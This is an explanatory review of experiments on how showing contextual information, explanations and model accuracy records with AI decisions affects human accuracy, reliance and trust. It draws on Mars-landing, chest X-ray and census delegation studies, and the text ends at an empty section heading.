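# Showing contextual information with model decisions: effects on human performance and trust over repeated trials

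## What is contextual information, and how is its effect on people tested?

In research on computer-aided decisions, contextual information is anything a display adds to a model's output to help a person judge the case or the model. For example, a model reads an X-ray, scores a loan application or predicts that a student will drop out, and a person who sees that output makes the final decision. The output, called the *model decision*, is often a single word. Designers can add information such as the patient's history, a chart of how similar applicants fared, or a line on how often the model gets such cases right. Researchers want to know whether these additions make people more accurate, slow them down, or change how they understand or trust the model. They mostly test this with experiments in which many people each decide a series of cases, some with the addition on screen and some without.

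### Case, data and model

*Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) defines contextual information very broadly, as anything beyond the simple prediction that helps people make better decisions. Its examples include facts the model never received, general lessons about AI, explanations and uncertainty scores.

This definition is broad, but one task can illustrate all the kinds of information it covers. Participants look at a person's census record and guess whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran the task with 1994 census data and eight attributes per record. Spitzer and colleagues used data from a later American survey, with four attributes per record.

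- Context about the case is a fact about the person in the record, or about their surroundings, whether or not the model also used it. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants saw a marital status that their version of the model lacked, and the screen marked it as extra information.
- Context about the data describes how outcomes are distributed. Next to each attribute, Zhang and colleagues printed a number out of ten. For executive and managerial jobs it was 5, because about half the people in such jobs earned over $50,000.
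- Context about the model describes how accurate it is on kinds of cases. Spitzer and colleagues let some participants open bar charts of the model's accuracy at each level of education.

Confidence scores belong with context about the model. Zhang and colleagues worded theirs as a track record: the model is correct so many times out of ten on individuals similar to this one. The number was really the model's own estimated probability, so the sentence was true only if those estimates matched actual outcomes. (They checked, and the match was very good.)

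An explanation describes why the model gave a particular output. In Zhang and colleagues' version, a bar for each attribute showed how far that attribute pushed the prediction above or below $50,000. Explanations count as contextual information under the wide definition, but there is good reason to track them separately, because they don't directly show how often the model is right.

Other papers classify this information differently. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) uses "context" only for information about the task and its environment, and treats explanation as an alternative way of helping people. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) separates predictions, information about predictions, and information about the model. The last group includes the data the model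 learned from, so a chart of incomes by occupation could belong there. Two papers can therefore both report an "effect of context" even though they showed participants entirely different information.

### One experiment from start to finish

Srivastava and Feigh's experiment followed the usual steps. They recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a briefing, completed a consent form and answered questions about how much they trust people and technology in general. An instructional video then explained that the participant commands a spacecraft orbiting Mars and must approve or abort a probe's landing, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer".

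Participants then completed six practice rounds, learning after each one whether they had decided correctly. Only those who got five of the six right went on to the ten main trials. A *trial* is one case put to one participant, ending in one recorded decision. In each main trial, participants studied six charts of the planned descent, gave their own verdict, saw the computer's, and then made a final decision. They received no *outcome feedback* during these trials, so they didn't learn the correct answers. At the end of the session, they filled out questionnaires on mental workload and trust in the computer.

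The *conditions*, the versions of the display being compared, differed in what came with the charts. One group got no additional information. Another first saw screens on the weather, the GPS signal and the expected entry angle. A third got a one-sentence explanation with the computer's verdict, and a fourth got both. Half of each group also had to grade every chart, which makes eight conditions. Srivastava and Feigh took the data for the first two groups from their own earlier experiments, so assignment to the four groups was not fully random.

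The Mission Computer was a script that gave wrong answers in four cases out of ten, always in particular weather. Simulated models like this are common. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found simulated models in 7. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, give a practical reason for using them. Their participants predicted which students would drop out. People in a pilot study were right 70% of the time, while simple real models were right more than 95% of the time. With a model that accurate, participants would do best to agree every time, and other information on the screen could have little effect. The researchers therefore used a simulated model that gave 11 right answers out of 15. The drawback is that scripted mistakes may not resemble the ones a real model makes.

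Studies differ a lot in when they give participants feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave it after every trial, in both the 20 training trials and the 40 main trials. Spillner and colleagues withheld it until the end so that it would not influence trust. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked participants to predict a simulated model's answers, and revealed those answers during the 20 training trials but not during the 20 test trials. The choice matters because participants learn from feedback, and without it they can judge a model only against their own opinion.

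### Who sees which condition, and when the model's answer appears

Each participant in a *between-subjects* design sees one condition. Spitzer and colleagues divided 240 people into four groups, which saw no additional information, charts about the data, charts about the model, or both types of chart. Each participant in a *within-subjects* design sees several conditions, and researchers compare that person's results across them.

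A within-subjects design tests each person both with and without context, which helps because people differ so much. Suppose context adds five points to everyone's accuracy, taking one person from 60% to 65% and another from 80% to 85%. If only the weaker person gets the context, the comparison is 65% against 80%, and context seems to lower accuracy by 15 points. Random assignment averages out such differences, but only if the groups are large. Comparing each person's two scores shows the five-point gain with just two people.

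The drawback is *carryover*, the influence of an earlier condition on behaviour in a later one. For example, someone who has read that half of executives earn over $50,000 still knows it after the chart disappears. *Counterbalancing* varies the order of conditions across participants so that each condition appears equally often in each position, but participants still remember what they saw earlier. Seeing only one condition is a problem for ratings, though. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) points out that participants in a between-subjects experiment rate a display with no other version to compare it to.

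Many studies combine between-participant and within-participant comparisons. Zhang and colleagues put nine people in each of eight conditions, and the condition determined whether a participant saw the model's confidence score. Every participant decided eight cases from each of five bands of model confidence, so the confidence level varied within participants.

Researchers also choose when to show the model's answer. In a *one-step* workflow, participants see it along with the case and decide once. In a *two-step* workflow, they answer first, then see the model's answer and may revise their own. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used the two-step workflow, largely because it shows what people thought before they saw the advice.

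The choice of workflow may also change what people do. Spillner and colleagues assigned 298 people to one of the two workflows, and the odds of accepting wrong advice were roughly 1.6 times as high in the two-step group. An earlier experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) suggested the opposite. Because the evidence is mixed, a finding about context from a two-step experiment may not apply in a workplace where the answer is on screen from the start.

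Spitzer and colleagues used a third arrangement, delegation, in which the participant either hands a case to the model or answers it themselves. Accuracy then covers both the model's answers on the delegated cases and the participant's answers on the rest.

### The measures, worked through on ten trials

Ruth and Tom are invented participants who do the income task in a two-step workflow. They give the same first answers. The task has only two possible answers, so a person and the model agree whenever both are right or both are wrong.

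| Trial | Model | First answer (both people) | Ruth's final answer | Tom's final answer | Ruth's seconds | Tom's seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | 14 | 24 |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 11 | 21 |
| 4 | right | right | right | right | 9 | 18 |
| 5 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 10 | 17 |
| 6 | wrong | right | wrong | right | 8 | 18 |
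| 7 | right | right | right | right | 8 | 16 |
| 8 | right | wrong | right | wrong | 7 | 15 |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | right | right | right | right | 5 | 14 |

The next table scores them. Its last three rows come from questions put to them after the tenth trial.

| Measure | How to count it | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers, out of all trials | 7/10 | 7/10 |
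| Decision time | Mean seconds from seeing the case to the final answer | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the model's, out of all trials | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Switch rate | Changes to the model's answer, out of trials where the first answer differed from it | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Overreliance | Final answers that match the model's, out of trials where it was wrong | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Underreliance | Final answers that reject the model's, out of trials where it was right | 0/7 | 2/7 |
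| Rated trust | Mean of three ratings from 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Rated understanding | One rating from 1 to 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tested understanding | Correct guesses of the model's answer on ten new cases | 5/10 | 8/10 |

Ruth and Tom are equally accurate but behave differently. Final accuracy equals first accuracy, plus the switches that fix a mistake, minus the switches that introduce one. Ruth adopts the model's answer every time they differ, which fixes three mistakes and introduces two, so she ends with 6 + 3 − 2 = 7 correct answers. Tom switches once, correctly, and ends with 6 + 1 − 0 = 7. The tie depends on this particular model. With a model that is right four times in ten, Ruth would drop to 4/10 if she kept adopting its answers. Researchers therefore need to measure *reliance*, how far a person's decisions follow the model's, separately from accuracy.

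Agreement is the crudest of these measures. Tom agrees with the model on six trials, but on five of those he had given the same answer before seeing the model's. For this reason, Spillner and colleagues warn that high agreement does not necessarily show trust. Zhang and colleagues treat the switch rate as the stricter measure, though researchers cannot measure it in a one-step workflow when the prediction is on screen.

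Overreliance and underreliance have no agreed formula. The table follows Spillner and colleagues in counting every trial with wrong advice as a chance to over-rely, which gives Tom an overreliance of 1/3 and an underreliance of 2/7. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) considers only trials where the first answer differed from the model's, which gives 0/2 and 2/3. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list divide both counts by the total number of initial disagreements, which gives 0/5 and 2/5. The same behaviour therefore produces an underreliance of 29%, 67% or 40%, and percentages from two papers are comparable only if the denominators match. Tom's overreliance differs between methods because of trial 9, where he and the model made the same mistake independently, and authors differ on whether that counts as reliance.

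*Rated trust* is what participants report on a questionnaire. Items in *From Evidence to Decision* include being confident in the decision aid, finding it very reliable, and being wary of it. Scorers reverse the wariness rating, so a 4 on a five-point scale becomes a 2. Ruth's ratings of 3, 4 and a reversed 2 average 3.0. She trusts the model less than Tom does even though she followed it on every trial, which can happen when someone doubts their own judgement more than the model's.

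Understanding can also be either self-rated or tested. The usual test is *forward simulation*, in which participants predict the model's answers on new cases. Ruth rated her understanding confidently, but her 5 out of 10 is what guessing would produce. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports the term "illusory confidence" for this gap. Other tests include factual questions and free-text descriptions of how the system works. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) cautions that multiple-choice versions can overestimate understanding, since people may guess the answer or recognise one they could not have produced.

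Results also depend on the kind of test. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), participants were best at spotting errors in a recommender system's output, which took them under 40 seconds a question. They were much worse at working out how a changed input would alter the output, which took nearly two minutes. Part of that gap is an artefact of the error questions having only two possible answers.

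### The person changes during the experiment

Most of these measures pool a person's trials, although people change as the trials go on. Ruth took 11.2 seconds per case over her first five trials and 6.8 over her last five, although the display stayed the same. People get quicker at the task, form a view of where the model fails, learn to read the charts or stop reading them, and get tired. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that trust and familiarity can differ considerably between first and later use, and that even unaided decisions may change once someone has worked with an algorithm. Only 51 of the 274 randomised experiments on algorithmic assistance in their review dealt with such changes in any way. In the others, researchers may have mistaken the effect of practice for an effect of the assistance,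 or practice may have hidden a real effect.

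## Do people decide better when they see more about the case?

Two groups of researchers have tested context about the case in detail. Both found that people decided better with it, but each result has a weakness. In one set of experiments, volunteers decided whether to land a simulated space probe. Those who saw the weather and other facts about the surroundings were right about 80% of the time, against 70% for those who got no extra help, but they also got other help from the computer. In the other set, radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays, and their estimates were slightly more accurate when they could also read the patient's clinical history. That gain depends on which experts decide what the right diagnosis was.

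### The first three landing experiments

The 2024 experiment by Srivastava and Feigh was the last of four that used the Mars-landing task. Participants were told that the Mission Computer had planned the descent using the weather, GPS and entry-angle facts shown on the context screens, so the screens contained no information that the computer didn't have.

*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) reports a first experiment in which a computer advised 90 participants and was always right. The answers participants gave before seeing the computer's tended to match it on 60% to 85% of trials without context and 80% to 95% with context. Since every match was a correct answer, context improved people's own first answers.

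People's final answers, however, matched the computer's about 90% of the time whether or not they had seen context (F(2,82) = 0.076, p = 0.93). The F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of differences at least this large if the display had no effect. People without context reached the same rate of agreement by switching to the computer's answer more often.

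The computer in this experiment was never wrong, so every switch to its answer fixed a mistake. That makes "over-reliance" the wrong term for the switching, though Srivastava and colleagues use it. The experiment shows that context can help people reach the right answer without advice, but it didn't test whether context protects them from bad advice.

*Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes two phases with 90 participants each. The computer was right in every scenario in the first phase and in 60% of them in the second. The researchers report that contextual information improved participants' first and final decisions and helped them tell when the computer would fail. The journal article *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (2024) reports the same benefits, along with less overreliance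 on the computer.

The third experiment varied how the context looked, from abstract summaries to overwhelming detail. According to Srivastava and Feigh's summary, accuracy and trust held up at every level of detail, so the benefit did not depend on one particular screen design.

### Context compared with explanation

The fourth experiment compared showing context with showing a one-sentence explanation of the computer's decision. It used data from 180 participants, who each made ten landing decisions with a computer that was right 60% of the time.

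| Measure | Result | Test across the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 70% with no aid, about 80% with context, explanation or both | F(3,172) = 8.787, p < 0.0001 |
| Final agreement with the computer | Somewhat lower with any aid | F(3,172) = 2.024, p = 0.11 |
| Changes of mind towards the computer's answer | Slightly more with explanation alone than with context | F(3,172) = 3.469, printed p < 0.0001 |
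| Time per trial | Longer with aids, mainly when participants also had to grade the charts | None given |
| Workload | More mental demand with any aid; slightly more effort with context than with explanation | Only mental demand differed reliably from no aid |
| Rated trust | Close to 1 in every group, on a scale from −3 to 3 | No reliable difference |

People with an aid judged about one more landing in ten correctly than people without one. Accepting every computer verdict would have scored 60%, so even the group without an aid was correcting some of the computer's mistakes. The three aided groups, including the one with both aids, did not differ reliably from one another.

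It may seem odd that accuracy rose by ten points while agreement barely moved. The reason is that aided participants followed more of the right verdicts and fewer of the wrong ones, and these two changes partly cancel when all trials are pooled. Let r be the share of right verdicts that people end up following, and w the share of wrong ones, which is overreliance. The computer is right on 60% of trials and there are only two possible answers, so:

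- accuracy = 0.6r + 0.4(1 − w)
- agreement = 0.6r + 0.4w

Srivastava and Feigh report that agreement with wrong verdicts fell towards 40% in the aided groups. If an aided group agreed with 40% of wrong verdicts and had 80% accuracy, it must have agreed with about 93% of right verdicts and 72% of verdicts overall. A group without an aid might agree with 90% of right verdicts and 60% of wrong ones, which would give it 70% accuracy and 78% overall agreement. The two groups would then differ by ten points in accuracy but only six in overall agreement.

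The same two equations raise a problem for one of the paper's main conclusions, that context reduces overreliance more than explanation does. Subtracting one from the other gives w = (agreement − accuracy + 0.4) / 0.8, so two groups with the same accuracy and agreement must have the same overreliance. Srivastava and Feigh found no reliable difference between context and explanation on either measure. Either overreliance was about equal in the two groups, or the experiment was too small to show the difference.

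Their evidence for the conclusion is that people who saw only an explanation changed their minds towards the computer's answer slightly more often. This measure counts good and bad changes together. It also depends on people's first answers, since someone who already agrees with the computer can't move towards its answer.

The test behind this result also contains an error. With these group sizes, an F of 3.469 gives a p of about 0.02, which is far weaker evidence than the printed "< 0.0001", so either the F or the p is wrong. Even a correct test of this kind would show only that the four groups were not all alike, not that context and explanation differ. The accuracy results contain a smaller error. The paper dismisses every effect except that of the aids, but the accompanying table shows that having to grade the charts also made a difference (p = 0.014).

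The reported times also need checking against the paper's own chart of times before anyone quotes them, because the unit may be wrong. The text gives an average of roughly 3 seconds for a trial without an aid, which is hardly enough time for a participant to read six charts, give an answer, read the verdict and answer again.

### What else differed between the landing groups

After viewing the three screens of contextual facts, people in the context group had to judge whether the surroundings were safe enough for a landing, which gave them a reason to think about the facts. The computer then showed them its own judgement on that question, which was always correct. If risky surroundings usually meant that the landing should be aborted, this was almost the same as giving them a second, always correct recommendation. The earlier experiments varied whether people answered questions about each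 screen, but every context group saw the computer's judgement, so none of the four experiments shows the effect of the facts alone.

The context also happened to include the fact that mattered most for judging the advice, because the computer failed only in particular weather and one of the three screens showed the weather. Designers of a real system seldom know in advance which facts are associated with its mistakes.

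The explanations had a similar advantage. When the computer was wrong, its explanation cited two or three charts that contradicted its verdict or were ambiguous, and the participant could check those charts. A real system might give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, so the 80% accuracy with explanations could be too optimistic for the same reason as the 80% with context.

The borrowed data for the groups with context and with no aid apparently came from a phase in which Srivastava and colleagues assigned people to conditions at random. The two groups with explanations were recruited later, so differences between the people recruited could explain part of any gap between them and the others. The practice test also removed the people who found the task hardest, possibly more from some groups than from others.

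Context, prompted judgement and a correct assessment together appear to have raised beginners' accuracy by about ten points, but how much of that gain came from context is unknown.

### Radiologists with and without the clinical history

The second body of work separates context from advice much more clearly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The results here come from the August 2026 draft of the paper, which first appeared in 2023. The model, CheXpert (2019), estimates the probability of various abnormalities from the X-ray image alone.

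The context was the patient's clinical history: the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model received none of this information, which can resolve ambiguities in an X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has a persistent cough, it is probably pus from an infection, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

Agarwal and colleagues tested four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the history, the X-ray with the model's predictions, and the X-ray with both. Every radiologist worked in all four. The researchers arranged this in three ways because each has its own drawback.

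| Arrangement | Radiologists | What each radiologist did |
|---|---|---|
| Every case once | 159 | Read 60 cases, 15 in each condition, with the conditions in random order |
| Every case four times | 33 | Read 60 cases in each of the four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| Without predictions, then with them | 35 | Read 50 cases without predictions and then the same 50 with them; half the cases came with the history |

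When people read each case only once, they have no earlier reading to remember, but researchers can't compare how the same person judges the same patient with and without a prediction. The other two arrangements allow that comparison, but people may remember what they saw before. The two-week gap was a *washout period*, a break meant to let them forget. It seems to have worked, since radiologists moved their estimates towards a prediction on the screen but not towards one they had seen in an earlier session.

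For each abnormality, the radiologist moved a slider to estimate how probable it was. Most chest abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers based the right answer on the judgment of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai hospital. The specialists assessed every case from the X-ray and the history, and an abnormality counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. A radiologist's error is the distance between their estimate and that answer, so an estimate of 30% for an abnormality that is present gives an error of 0.70. The main analysis covers two broad abnormalities, one of the lungs and one of the heart and the centre of the chest.

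With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226. The history lowered it by 0.009, or 4%, with a *standard error* of 0.004. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, and researchers usually treat an effect about twice its standard error as reliable. The model's predictions made no detectable difference, since the error rose by 0.003, also with a standard error of 0.004. The history added only about 8 seconds and the predictions about 6 to an average of 154 seconds per case.

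The lack of benefit from the predictions is surprising, because the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists took its predictions into account. When they saw a prediction, the average distance between their estimates and the model's fell by 0.040, from 0.212. Predictions helped when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was unsure, and these effects cancelled out on average.

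### How far the benefit of the history depends on the experts

The five specialists who set the right answers had read the clinical history themselves. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of setting the right answer, the effect of the history changed a good deal.

| Who set the right answer | Effect of the history on error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists who saw the X-ray and the history | −0.009 | 0.004 |
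| The same specialists, counting only the clear cases | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| Other participants who saw the X-ray and the history | −0.014 | 0.004 |
| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.003 | 0.004 |

With the history, radiologists agreed more with experts who had also read it, but no more with colleagues who had not. The history may contain real evidence about the disease, in which case reference answers based on the X-ray alone are worse, and radiologists who use the history well are wrongly marked down. Or reading the same notes may draw people towards the same opinion, whether or not it is correct. The first explanation is plausible, since doctors have good reasons to take a history. Only an independent record of what each patient had could settle the question, and no such record exists for most of these abnormalities.

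Two further checks weaken the result. The researchers corrected for differences in how radiologists use the probability scale by matching each person's estimates to how often the abnormality was present. This shrank the effect of the history to −0.002, with a standard error of 0.003. In a separate check, they used only the first condition each radiologist worked in, to exclude any influence from earlier conditions. The effect was −0.004, but with a standard error of 0.017, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Agarwal and colleagues call their results robust, but that description fits the absence of a clear gain from predictions better than the gain from the history.

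### Two errors in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues attribute to two errors the fact that radiologists can do worse when they get an accurate prediction, even though they have more information. A small invented example shows how these errors work.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A radiologist looks for a shadow on each patient's X-ray, and a model uses the same X-rays to flag some of the patients.

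| What the radiologist and the model find | With the disease | Without the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow and flag | 144 | 96 |
| Shadow, no flag | 16 | 64 |
| Flag, no shadow | 16 | 64 |
| Neither | 24 | 576 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

The calculation is easiest in odds. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds of disease are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. Shadows appear in 160 of the 200 patients with the disease (80%) and in 160 of the 800 without it (20%). A shadow is therefore four times as common in patients with the disease, so seeing one multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

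Now the model flags the same patient. Among all patients, a flag is also four times as common with the disease as without it. A radiologist who treats the flag as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by four again and gets 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of disease. But in the table, 240 patients have both a shadow and a flag, and only 144 of them, or 60%, have the disease. The radiologist has counted part of the evidence twice, because the flag depends largely on the same shadow. Among patients with a shadow, a flag is only 1.5 times as common with the disease.

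Agarwal and colleagues call this error *signal dependence neglect*: people treat their own evidence and the model's as independent when the two overlap. The other error is *automation neglect*, which means giving the prediction too little weight compared with one's own evidence. They estimated both with this equation, in which ideal weights would be 1:

log odds of the final estimate = b × (evidence from the prediction) + d × (log odds from one's own evidence)

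The best-fitting version assumed that radiologists ignore the overlap completely. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists used only about a quarter of the prediction's apparent strength.

In the example, a weight of 0.26 turns the factor of 4 into 4 to the power 0.26, which is about 1.4. The radiologist ends up at 59%, almost exactly the correct 60%, but only by luck. If the model had reacted only to the shadow, the flag would add no evidence and the right answer would be 50%. If the model had used entirely separate evidence, the right answer would be 80%. A radiologist who ignores overlap would still say 59% in both cases, which is too high in the first and too low in the second.

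Giving a prediction too little weight cannot by itself make decisions worse than having no prediction, provided people weigh their own evidence correctly, because they still adjust their estimates in the right direction, only not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between the prediction and their own evidence can make them adjust in the wrong direction. About 15% of the answers in the experiment were positive, so a prediction of 30% looks like a sign of disease. But for a radiologist who has already seen a large shadow, it may be evidence against disease, because X-rays with such shadows usually get higher predictions. When predictions fell between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

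Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by what this theory implies. In 25% of them, radiologists should move in the right direction without going too far, and the predictions lowered the error by 0.095. In 23%, they should move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the other 52%, they should move in the right direction but perhaps too far, and the error rose by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three changes add up to about +0.002, which is why the average error barely changed.

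The finding that people ignore overlap is better supported than the finding that they favour their own evidence over the model's. When the researchers corrected for how each radiologist uses the probability scale, the weight on the model's evidence (b) rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own evidence (d) fell to 0.64. The weights were then almost equal, so little of the tendency to favour one's own evidence remained. The version in which people ignore overlap still fitted best. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

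Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should read which cases, given how radiologists behave, and found that most should go either to the model alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its predictions. The result depends on a model from 2019 and on radiologists trained to use it with written instructions, a video and fifty example cases. A better model or longer training could change the answer. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the predictions.

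### New evidence, or a way to check the model

The two sets of studies test different kinds of context, which help in different ways. The radiologists saw facts that the model lacked, while the volunteers saw facts that the computer had supposedly already used.

Facts that the model lacks add evidence even if the model makes perfect use of everything it has. In the example, a patient with a shadow and a flag has a 60% chance of disease, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose the patient's history, which the model doesn't see, mentions a cough that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, whatever the X-ray looks like. The odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or an 82% chance.

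If the history works this way, it should help whether or not a prediction is on the screen. The radiologists' results fit that, since the benefit of the history differed by only 0.001 between cases with and without predictions. But the standard error of that difference was 0.005, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Showing people the facts a model has used can't help them do better than the model if it uses those facts perfectly. In the first landing experiment, the computer was always right, so context couldn't improve on its answers. The facts become useful when the model uses them badly, because a person can then notice where it goes wrong. In the fourth experiment, following every verdict would get six landings out of ten right, while working out which weather caused the mistakes and reversing the verdict there would get all ten right. The aided groups got about eight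 right, without outcome feedback in the main trials.

This second kind of context can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. For example, a commander sees a dust storm, leans towards aborting, and then takes the computer's "abort" as independent confirmation, although it may be based on the same storm. Telling people which facts the model used may not prevent this. Agarwal and colleagues told their radiologists that the model saw only the X-ray, and tested them on this before they began. The radiologists still combined its predictions with their own reading as if the two were independent.

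## Do people decide better when they know the data and the model's record?

In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people who could open charts of the data and of the model's accuracy did about seven percentage points better than people who had neither. People who had only one kind did slightly better, but the differences could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, each group saw more information about the model than the one before, and final accuracy was almost the same in all groups. Both experiments were too small to rule out moderate benefits.

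### Keeping a case or handing it over

Spitzer and colleagues gave each of their 240 participants 12 census records, drawn at random from a pool of 60. Each of the four groups had about 60 participants. For each record, participants used two sliders to rate how well suited they and the model were to judge it. They then kept the record or delegated it to the model, without seeing the model's answer. They could open their group's charts with a button, and they had to spend at least ten seconds on each record.

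Participants made all twelve choices before they classified any records. They then classified every record, including those they had delegated, and rated how difficult each was. Spitzer and colleagues separated the two stages so that reflecting on one case would not change how people rated themselves or delegated on the next. The drawback is that people at work often learn how hard their cases are by attempting them, which these participants could not do before choosing.

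Team accuracy, in the table below, covers delegated and kept cases together.

| Difference from the group with no context | Data charts | Model charts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy (percentage points) | +1.7 | +2.5 | +7.2 |
| p for team accuracy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| Cases delegated, out of 12 | −0.85 | +0.97 | +0.68 |
| Cognitive load (points on a five-point scale) | +0.11 | +0.24 | +0.29 |

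The p-values come from one-sided tests for improvement, corrected for the number of comparisons. The group with both kinds of chart also did better than each group with only one kind (p = 0.013 for both). Two of the six delegation differences in the published table are inconsistent with the other four, so the delegation row here uses the figures implied by those four.

The paper concludes that data charts lead people to delegate less and model charts lead them to delegate more. The clearest evidence is that people shown model charts delegated 1.8 more cases out of 12 than people shown data charts (p = 0.011). Neither group differed reliably from the group with no context.

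Most of the 7.2-point gain in team accuracy must have come from people choosing better which cases to delegate, or giving better answers on the cases they kept. Delegating more cases would also have raised team accuracy, even if people had picked them at random, because the model was more accurate than the participants. But people with both kinds of chart delegated only 0.68 more cases out of 12, or about 6% of the total. Even if the model was 30 points more accurate than they were on those cases, this would add only 1.7 points.

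Even so, no group's team accuracy exceeded the model's own. Participants would have done at least as well, on average, by delegating everything.

### Why one kind of chart may not be enough

To delegate well, people need to compare their own chance of being right with the model's. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the data charts help people judge only their own chance, while the model charts show only how often the model is right. For example, if a data chart shows that nine in ten people in an occupation earn less than $50,000, a participant who guesses "less" will usually be right. If half of them do, that guess will be right only about half the time.

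An invented example shows how much the second piece of information can add. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of case, and people know that, on average, they are right 67.5% of the time and the model is right 77.5% of the time. For each kind of case, they choose their own answer or the model's, whichever looks more likely to be right given what they know.

| Own chance | Model's chance | Knows only the averages | Also knows own chance | Also knows model's chance | Knows both |
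|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | delegates: 90% | keeps: 80% | delegates: 90% | delegates: 90% |
| 80% | 65% | delegates: 65% | keeps: 80% | keeps: 80% | keeps: 80% |
| 55% | 90% | delegates: 90% | delegates: 90% | delegates: 90% | delegates: 90% |
| 55% | 65% | delegates: 65% | delegates: 65% | keeps: 55% | delegates: 65% |
| Team accuracy | | 77.5% | 78.75% | 78.75% | 81.25% |

Either piece of information alone adds 1.25 points, and both together add 3.75. People who know only their own chance of being right keep the first kind of case, although the model is even better at it. People who know only the model's chance keep the last kind, although they are even worse at it than the model.

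Participants' choices are consistent with their comparing themselves to the model. In a regression on all 2,880 choices, rating oneself ten points higher on the slider cut the odds of delegating by about 62%, while rating the model ten points higher roughly doubled them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined 7,200 choices by 240 people about whether to delegate to a scripted AI assistant. It also found that those who believed the assistant was more accurate delegated more, and those who were more confident in themselves delegated less.

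The comparison helps only if people's estimates are right. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) found that people often lack *metaknowledge*, the ability to judge what they know. They ran two main experiments with 902 people, who sorted images into categories alongside an image-recognition model. The pair outperformed the model alone when the model passed images to people, but not when people passed images to the model. The researchers then taught participants to keep an image if they were certain and delegate it otherwise. Participants followed the rule diligently but improved only slightly, because they often couldn't tell which of their answers were right.

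People can also misjudge the model's accuracy. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues learned from outcome feedback how often the assistant was right, but they adjusted their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence justified. This is a reason to show people the model's record directly.

### How large a gain the experiment could detect

The results for a single kind of chart are inconclusive. Each group's accuracy is based on 720 decisions (60 people deciding 12 cases each), so the gains of 1.7, 2.5 and 7.2 percentage points amount to only 12, 18 and 52 extra correct answers.

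Suppose team accuracy is about two-thirds. If all participants are equally good, then:

- standard error of one group's accuracy = √(0.667 × 0.333 / 720) = 0.0176, or about 1.8 points
- standard error of the difference between two groups = √2 × 0.0176 = 0.025, or 2.5 points

The second figure changes little with the assumed accuracy, from 2.6 points at 50% to 2.3 at 75%. It is roughly a minimum, because differences in people's skill add to the variation between groups.

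The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from roughly 3 points worse to 7 points better for data charts alone, and from roughly 2 points worse to 7 points better for model charts alone. Each kind of chart might therefore do nothing, or might help almost as much as the two together appeared to. If one kind truly added three points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in four.

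Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless write that a single kind of context "fails to improve" performance and discuss possible reasons, though it may not have failed. Showing both kinds together probably does improve performance, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the interval runs from about 2 to 12 points.

The paper also suggests that the two kinds of chart reinforce each other. The gain from both exceeds the sum of the separate gains by 7.2 − 1.7 − 2.5 = 3.0 points. That figure combines the results of four groups, so its standard error is larger, at least about 3.5 points. The invented example shows that this is possible, but the experiment doesn't show that it happened.

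### Confidence, difficulty and mental effort

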